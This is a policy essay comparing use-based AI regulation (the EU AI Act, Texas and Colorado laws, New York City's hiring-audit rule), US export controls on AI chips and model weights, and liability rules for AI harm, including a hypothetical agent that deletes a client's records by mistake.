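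The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions and advertising. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV ranker changes that purpose, so the Act treats the company as the provider.

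None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, adopted that July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to Data Protection Report, the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards. A company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the matching duty. Legislators can quickly name a use such as hiring, but somebody still has to work out how accurate a hiring tool must be.

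### The exemption for minor roles

Plenty of software in a personnel office has nothing to do with who gets hired. Article 6(3) of the Act therefore exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify in four ways:

- It does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the job they are for.
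- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a manager's written assessment.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as one interviewer marking lower than the others, and doesn't replace the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically assessing personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. A CV ranker does this, so it stays high-risk even if a manager makes every final decision.

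The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies and must record its reasons before putting the system on the market. A wrong decision may go unnoticed until a regulator asks for that record.

### Consequential decisions in Texas and Colorado

Several American states have tried rules based on the kind of decision an AI system influences. In the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed in December 2024, an AI system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". The bill listed 13 areas in which a decision could be consequential, including parole, housing, insurance and elections. A factor was substantial only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor.

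The bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. The bill exempted small businesses.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought the third condition ruined the bill. An earlier draft had covered any "contributing factor". Scherer told Fortune that under the new wording a company could escape the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations (Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*).

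Suppose a program scores 500 applicants, a manager interviews the top 20 and one of them gets the job. The score alone eliminated 480 applicants, but the interviews probably counted for more in choosing among the other 20. A court looking at each stage would find that the score was a substantial factor in the first cut, while a company looking only at the final choice could say in good faith that the manager's judgment outweighed it. Scherer's worry is reasonable, because nobody outside the company can see how much weight the score and the manager's judgment each received.

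Texas enacted a much narrower law instead. Only government agencies and health-care providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the employment law firm Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*. The law also rules out claims based on unequal results alone. It took effect on January 1, 2026, but the state's complaint portal was not yet live in late May, according to Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026).

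Colorado was the first to pass a law of this kind, in 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as modelled on the EU's law, with a narrower idea of risk. Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, which will apply from January 1, 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

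The Colorado General Assembly's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions in seven areas: education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when software "materially influences" one of those decisions, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This threshold is much lower than Texas's. The employer with 500 applicants couldn't avoid the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's results, because the score clearly shaped who got an interview.

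That employer would have to post a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to explain the part the software played. It would also have to let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer a human review only where this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to what the software produced.

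Colorado's law still has to specify the technology it covers. It excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning, so it would probably exclude the loan officer's homemade points system but not a fitted scorecard.

### One job advert

Dean Ball's *Texas Plows Ahead*, published in Hyperdimensional, applies HB 1709 to an ordinary hire. An employer might use AI to write the job description, advertise it on social media, keep out bots, filter applications, pull details from CVs, schedule interviews and set the salary. Ball argues that each of these seven uses would probably need its own impact assessment. Other laws differ a good deal on this.

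| Step | HB 1709 as filed | Colorado's new law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot drafts the advert | Doubtful, though Ball thought it likely | Not covered | Probably not high-risk |
| A platform's algorithm chooses who sees it | Probably covered | Not covered, because advertising is excluded | High-risk, by name |
| A program ranks the applicants | Covered if the ranking outweighs every other factor | Covered | High-risk |
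| A program schedules interviews | Doubtful | Not covered | Probably exempt |

As Ball argues for the first row, a job description can affect who has access to the job. If the chatbot adds "degree required" and nobody deletes it, people without degrees lose their chance. But HB 1709 applied only if the AI's output outweighed everything else in the decision, and employers who read and edit a draft have usually chosen the requirements themselves. Ball's reading therefore seems too broad for most adverts, though a cautious company might have written the assessment anyway. Colorado's law is unlikely to apply, because it covers software that processes personal data to help judge an individual, and an advert isn't about any individual. It also excludes tools that people use only for tasks such as drafting and translating.

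The second row matters more. If a platform shows a warehouse job mostly to men, women who would have applied never hear of it. Nobody rejects them, so they have no decision to challenge. The EU includes targeted job adverts in its list of high-risk uses for this kind of reason. The platform's algorithm alone would have chosen who saw the advert, so under HB 1709 its output would have outweighed every other factor. Ball assumed that the employer would have to assess the algorithm of every platform it advertised on, but the bill put that duty on whoever "deploys" a system, which describes the platform better than the employer.

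Colorado's blanket exclusion for advertising is hard to defend. The legislature could have excluded adverts in general but still covered those for jobs, housing and loans. That would have avoided the absurdity of a notice on every shoe advert.

The Texas bill also had a drafting problem that might have defeated Ball's example. It protected "consumers" but defined them to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, so a job applicant might have had no protection even though "employment opportunity" was on the list. Colorado's law expressly counts job applicants as consumers.

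Ball put the possible fines for the seven missing assessments at $350,000 to $1.4 million. The upper figure looks too high, because the bill set fines of $50,000 to $100,000 for an ordinary violation, or at most $700,000 for seven. It reserved the $200,000 maximum for banned uses and violations that couldn't be fixed. An employer would also have had 30 days to fix the problem before being fined. Continued violations could have added daily fines of up to $40,000.

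### Compliance in New York City

New York City has had a use-based rule for hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and put a notice with the job listing. Auditors compare how often the tool selects each group. If it passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law doesn't set a minimum.

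For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). The low figures don't prove violations, because this is the New York rule that the California report criticised for letting firms judge whether it covered them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion, so employers without audits or notices may not have used a covered tool.

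A later audit by the New York State Comptroller makes the innocent explanation harder to believe. It covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.) City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, which cites the audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints. The city has promised to be more active.

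More inspectors would only partly solve the problem. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials struggled to spot violations when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI. The disclosure that the law requires is also the main evidence that the law applies, so an employer that breaks the law by publishing nothing also hides the violation. One remedy would be to make every large employer declare each year whether it uses such a tool, so that failing to declare would be a violation.

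Colorado may run into the same trouble. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### The case for use rules

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the best-known supporters of regulating use. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on the firm's website, Perault (2025) argues that governments put no duties on the developers of the protocols behind email and the web, but held people responsible for how they used them. Perault adds that rules on building models would burden start-ups most, because they can't pay dozens of lawyers, and would leave consumers no safer from fraud. The firm invests in technology start-ups and would profit if AI developers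 had fewer duties, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

Part of the case for use-based rules is plainly right. A lender can refuse thousands of people a loan using an old scorecard that took almost no computing power to build and has no dangerous skills. No compute or capability threshold would cover it. The academics Kevin Frazier and Andrew Reddie make the same point about cars in Tech Policy Press. A big pickup truck that an experienced driver takes through a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a small Fiat driven at 90 by an inexperienced teenager.

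Use rules can also draw on regulators who already know the setting. An insurance commissioner has seen unfair underwriting before and can recognise it without expertise in machine learning. Colorado's law relies on this existing oversight. It treats insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms as compliant, exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, and accepts the notices that lenders already send under federal credit law.

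### Risks outside the listed uses

Some dangers arise before anyone uses a model for a listed purpose. Astra had no customers when OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on it in August 2026. A laboratory that uses a model to speed up its own research isn't hiring, lending or insuring, so neither Annex III nor Colorado's list would cover that work. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users can seldom detect a flaw that arose in training.

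Use rules are also hard to enforce at scale. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulates only use, the police must pursue each fraud separately, while the developer has little or no duty to prevent them. Ball accepts use rules but thinks they aren't enough on their own, and that the developer can often prevent such harms more cheaply.

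Legislators also struggle to list uses in advance. The October 2024 draft of the Texas bill, which Ball reviewed in Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer*, counted decisions about food and surveillance as consequential. By December, legislators had removed both and added "constitutionally protected services or products." Ball asked whether an electrician who uses a language model to write bids affects customers' access to a service. The European Commission can add new uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas.

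A rule on hiring tools imposes compliance costs on every employer that buys one, while a rule on frontier developers affects only a handful of companies. Those employers may include the start-ups that a16z wants to protect. Ball feared that HB 1709 would force businesses to rewrite assessments constantly, because developers update language models almost monthly. He overstated the burden, since the bill counted a modification as substantial only if it increased the risk of discrimination, and let one assessment cover a group of comparable systems. Still, each employer would have had to assess much the same product. Colorado's legislature seems to have accepted the objection about cost when it replaced assessments with notices and explanations.

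### Settings and acts

Perault's own examples of murder, fraud and a hammer used as a weapon all involve rules about conduct. The law against murder applies to an act wherever it happens, whereas Annex III applies to the settings it lists even if nobody there does anything wrong. A lawmaker who agreed with Perault would want fraud law enforced more vigorously and would have no reason to pass anything like Annex III. The phrase "regulate use" hides this disagreement. Frazier and Reddie's example of a speeding Fiat is also mostly about conduct, though it raises a question about licensing too.

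An employer whose hiring tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women faces different rules in New York City, Colorado and Texas. New York City requires the employer to publish the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.75. From January, Colorado will require it to post a notice and explain each rejection, whatever the ratio. The employer violates the Texas law as enacted only if someone intended to discriminate, although The Texas Lawbook points out that federal employment law allows claims based on unequal results without proof of intent.

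Conduct rules reach harm in settings nobody thought to list, and they leave harmless users alone. But they usually depend on the victim knowing that something happened. A rejected applicant can't sue over a ranking she has never heard of, and notices are meant to tell her about it. For hiring and lending, the two kinds of rule therefore work better together than either alone. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Alphabet and Microsoft help fund, objected that HB 1709 would add a third layer to federal and state discrimination law. The objection is fair for duplicate liability but weaker for disclosure, which those existing laws generally don't provide.

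A carelessly worded ban on a use can also ban a capability. The first Texas draft prohibited any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent, and Ball pointed out that this described every language model on the market. The December version dropped that clause but still outlawed any AI system capable of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. If someone could trick an image generator into making one such picture, the generator would have been illegal for everyone, including an architect who used it only to draw buildings.

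## Export controls on chips, models, buyers and end uses

An AI chip leaving the United States can need an export licence because of its speed, its destination, its buyer or the buyer's planned use. For a short time the law also covered the trained weights of some models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs this system. The exporter's main duty is to get a licence before shipping, whichever trigger applies, so export law is a good place to compare the triggers.

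BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which nearly always means a refusal. Its strictest rules concern countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over them because TSMC uses American technology.

### Scoring a chip

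The main control on AI chips is entry 3A090 of the US control list. BIS's formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's top speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The score is therefore trillions of operations a second times bits per number. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does a chip that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

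A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, which is half that figure, or 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by the 16 bits gives a score of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The H200 has the same processor with faster memory, so it gets the same score.

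| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s |

Performance density is a chip's score divided by the area of its processor, which is about 814 square millimetres for all three chips. BIS uses it to control chips that are small but advanced. If a company split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each would score 3,958, which is under 4,800. But their density would still be 19.4, and 3A090 also covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The company would have to split the design into ten chips to get each one under 1,600, and a buyer would lose a lot of speed passing data between them.

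A second tier covers data-centre chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's score is 32 points too low for the first test and its density is 0.3 too low for the second, so it needs no licence under the published criteria.

The entry depends on a chip's purpose as well as its speed. It does not cover chips with a performance score below 4,800 if their maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which exempts most gaming graphics cards.

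### Designing chips to fit the rule

BIS set the 4,800 line in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), but at first the line applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its link speed cut to 400, and later the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400.

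Slow links matter because large models are trained on thousands of chips, which must keep sharing their results. Skilled engineers can make up for some of the loss. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, whose training compute was far below the American and European thresholds.

A year later, in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the condition on links between chips and added one on performance density, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20. Chiao noted in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* that the new criteria still allowed a chip with little computing power and high transfer rates.

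The H20's strength was its memory speed. To produce each token of text, a chip has to read all of a model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 48 for an H100. The H20 is faster at this task even though its score is 15% of the H100's. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because calculation speed then matters more.

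In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS didn't change its published criteria, so the H20 still fell within every limit in the regulations. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the chip.

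Since late 2024, entry 3A090 has also covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately to China, but not memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. Nvidia would therefore have needed a licence to ship the H20's memory to China by itself.

Like Korobkin's reveller at 99 decibels, Nvidia designed chips to stay just within the limits, and each time it kept whatever capabilities the criteria didn't measure. The controls still had some effect, since by BIS's score a company that had trained a model on H800s would have needed nearly seven times as many H20s to replace them. The redesigns were also public, so BIS knew what Chinese customers could buy. BIS can change its rules quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment, but it still took a year to restrict the A800.

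### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The H200 is better than the H20 on every measure in the table above. BIS put the policy into effect the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The 4,800 threshold didn't change, so the H200 still needs a licence. But BIS now considers applications to export to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial. Memory bandwidth, the gap that the H20 had exploited, is now part of a published test.

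To get the case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify several things:

- American customers can get the chip without delay, and making more for China won't use up factory capacity that they need.
- Shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese customer will check who uses the chips remotely.

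The exporter must also list remote users who are based in China and seven other places, or owned by companies there. These terms combine a threshold for the chip with checks on the buyer and the people behind the buyer. Two of the terms concern American supply and have little to do with what the chip could be used for, though the cap does limit the danger indirectly. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

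Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". That is a reason to keep moving a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the H200 became acceptable nine months after the H20 was deemed unacceptable.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Someone in Singapore who wants to resell the same H200 chip to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial.

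### Model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips and sorted countries into tiers. It also created entry 4E091, the first US export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

BIS left out open-weight models for two main reasons. Export regulations generally don't cover information that anybody can obtain, and a licence makes little sense for a file on a public website. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, because the best of them were less capable than the best closed ones. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the leading open model, even if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because there was no point in restricting it when a better one was freely available.

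This reasoning is sound up to a point, but it meant that a developer might, oddly, have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in India but not to publish them to everyone, including laboratories in China. The control would also have weakened whenever a company released a stronger open model, regardless of BIS's view of the dangers.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Commerce said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those objections were mainly about chips, but the decision also covered the control on weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the rule. It also removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU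 Remote Access* (2026).

BIS hasn't replaced the entry for weights, and the government has gone back to controlling the computers that produce them. Closed weights can probably still need a licence if a company sends them to a listed buyer or for a military purpose. But they are most likely to reach a hostile government through theft, which licensing doesn't prevent. For now, protection against theft depends mostly on companies' own safety frameworks.

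### Listed buyers and their subsidiaries

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that might not otherwise need one, such as ordinary laptops.

For years the list covered only the organisations it named, so a legally separate subsidiary could generally buy what its parent couldn't. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%. A distributor owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered, even if the list didn't name it.

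The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the administration suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as giving the truce more time. While the suspension lasts, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named, though an exporter that suspects the subsidiary is a front still takes a risk by selling to it.

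The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for other goods. A separate rule requires a licence to send such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever the company is located. A Singapore subsidiary of a listed Chinese company would therefore need a licence to buy H100s, but it might be able to buy chips below the 3A090 thresholds without one.

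Even with the affiliates rule in force, a listed company could have stayed below its ownership threshold by selling part of its stake in an affiliate and keeping 49%. BIS warned exporters to treat large minority stakes as a red flag, but that only obliges them to investigate further.

### Military uses and supercomputers

Some controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. US rules restrict exports intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military intelligence and, in China and several other countries, for military use in general. The 2022 chip rule added a control on items for a "supercomputer" in China. A modest processor that a Chinese carmaker could buy without a licence therefore needed one if it was going into a supercomputer.

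BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. At the H100's top 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations a second, about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. The use control therefore has a fixed threshold much like the one for chips, but it applies to the whole machine.

Most of these controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. The definition doesn't help much with a buyer who lies convincingly. It also doesn't help with an honest buyer who later changes its mind, so BIS treats some changes of use as new transfers that need their own licence.

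### Renting chips in another country

Export law developed around goods that cross borders. Renting computing power over the internet doesn't move any goods, and BIS long treated it as a service outside its rules. A Chinese company that couldn't import 5,000 H100s could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia and train the same model.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap by controlling the chips in the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that rents a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau, or owned by companies there. A data centre abroad also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. Operators already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

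Morrison Foerster puts the significant volume at a combined score of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so a data centre could rent up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. At half their top speed, those chips would take about nine months to do 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's compute threshold. That is slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but it isn't negligible. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by splitting the chips between two linked buildings. A company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training one large model but would work for running many copies of a finished one.

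The rule has an exception based on use. Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, need no licence because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. A Chinese video company may therefore rent thousands of chips without a licence to recommend clips, but not to train a language model on the same machines. The data centre's operator has to find out which the customer is doing, and the customer has an incentive to describe its work as recommendation.

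In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control remote access itself. The bill would add to the November rule, which concerns data centres abroad. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia falls outside that rule because the rental doesn't cause anyone to export them. A statute would also give BIS clearer legal authority, since Morrison Foerster describes some of what the agency says about the legality of past rentals as "contestable".

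### Smuggling and the choice of trigger

In December 2025, on the day President Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to court documents, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

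A year later prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China for a company called Megaspeed, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The executive hasn't been convicted. AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) put the size of one alleged scheme at $2.5 billion.

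| Trigger | Current control | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Licence for data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more | Redesign the chip, which is legal |
| Destination | Licence for China and many other countries | Ship through a country that needs no licence |
| Buyer | Licence for organisations on the Entity List | Buy through an unlisted company |
| Use | Licence for military uses, supercomputers and large rentals to Chinese companies | Lie about the purpose, or change it later |

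The smugglers in the Texas case hid what the goods were and who would get them, but nobody needed to dispute that an H100 exceeded the control threshold. A laboratory can measure a chip, but no test of the chip shows where it will be next month. Controls on buyers and uses depend much more than chip controls do on declarations made by the people with the most to hide.

BIS has responded by relying less on those statements. It now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A buyer's country is a crude proxy for that risk, since a Malaysian hospital must now wait for a licence because other people in Malaysia might be smugglers. But the rule also stops a front company from avoiding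 the licence requirement by giving a Kuala Lumpur address.

Chip factories face a similar presumption, which BIS introduced after a chip that TSMC had made for another Chinese designer turned up in a Huawei processor. A factory must assume that an advanced chip is above the 4,800 line and meant for data centres unless it can show otherwise, for example with figures from a BIS-approved designer or a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. The customer's word isn't enough. Reversing the default in this way would also make capability tests harder to game, but it is easier to do for chips because a factory can count transistors.

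## Liability for harm caused by AI

Liability law applies after somebody has suffered harm, whereas export licensing applies before a chip leaves the country. Whether anyone else has to pay for the harm often depends on how a court classifies what happened.

| Claim | What the court examines | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | How somebody behaved | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss that resulted |
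| Product liability | Whether a product was defective | That the thing is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the loss |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | What kind of activity it was | That the activity is abnormally dangerous, and that this danger caused the loss |

Blasting is the usual example of the third kind. A company that blasts rock pays for its neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution.

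### The deleted records

Suppose a bookkeeping firm tells an AI agent to remove duplicate files. The agent mistakes seven years of a client's records for duplicates and deletes the only copies. Rebuilding the records costs the client $30,000. The firm bought the agent from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model.

In a negligence claim, the obvious defendant is the bookkeeping firm. If it kept no backups and let the agent delete files permanently without asking anyone, it was probably careless. If it tested the agent on copies and made backups that failed for an unrelated reason, it may have acted reasonably, in which case the client would lose. The software company and the developer are harder to sue because they hold most of the evidence of what they knew about such mistakes. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the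 client might have to rely on its contract with the firm.

A product liability claim would be against the software company, and perhaps the developer as the maker of a component. The client wouldn't have to show that either was careless. An agent that permanently deletes files without a confirmation step looks badly designed, since adding that step would cost almost nothing. But product liability in the United States mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, and a court might not regard computer files as property.

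The third claim would almost certainly fail. For such a claim, American courts generally require an uncommon activity that poses a high risk of physical harm even when done with reasonable care, and tidying files is neither uncommon nor physically dangerous. The client could therefore recover the full $30,000 from the firm or the software company, or get nothing, depending on the claim and the court.

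### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product, along with electricity and raw materials. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, because the old one covers only products marketed before then. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, which Germany's parliament did in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

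Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This exception suits AI agents because their makers keep changing them.

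The claimant has to prove the defect, but disclosure rules and presumptions make this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

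Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If the flaw lay in the model, the injured person could sue the frontier developer as well as the software company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is liable too. A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. None of these companies can limit their liability to the victim by contract.

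If the bookkeeping firm's client is a bakery company, it can't claim, because only human beings can. A baker who trades under her own name would also fail, because the directive covers lost data only if they aren't used for professional purposes. But it excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. Damage to a laptop used for both invoices and holiday photos is therefore covered, while the loss of a spreadsheet that tracks both business and household spending apparently isn't. A retired teacher who lost her family papers would have a better case, though the software company might argue that the bookkeeper was using them professionally.

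The directive's articles don't mention AI, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the agent meets the AI Act's definition. A hand-written script that deleted the same files would also count as a product. The directive's limits depend mostly on the kind of harm. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so a borrower wrongly turned down by a credit scorecard has no claim under it.

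Two of the directive's exceptions matter for AI. The first covers free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract business is probably still liable, because free supply can be commercial. The second lets manufacturers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers can't predict much of what their models will do, so they may rely heavily on this defence. It depends on what the whole field knew, so a developer can't use its own poor testing as an excuse. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

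### The law the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive covering claims that somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People making such claims would therefore have to rely on national law, which differs across the EU's 27 countries.

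Accidents with AI agents have since revived the debate over liability. The debate now includes harm that happens during testing, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The Product Liability Directive covers such harm poorly, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the centrist parties supporting Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, disagree about bringing AI liability rules back. A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers and the software inside them, but it gives no claim to businesses that lose data or people whom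 a biased system turns down, which is a stronger argument for a second law.

### Is a chatbot a product?

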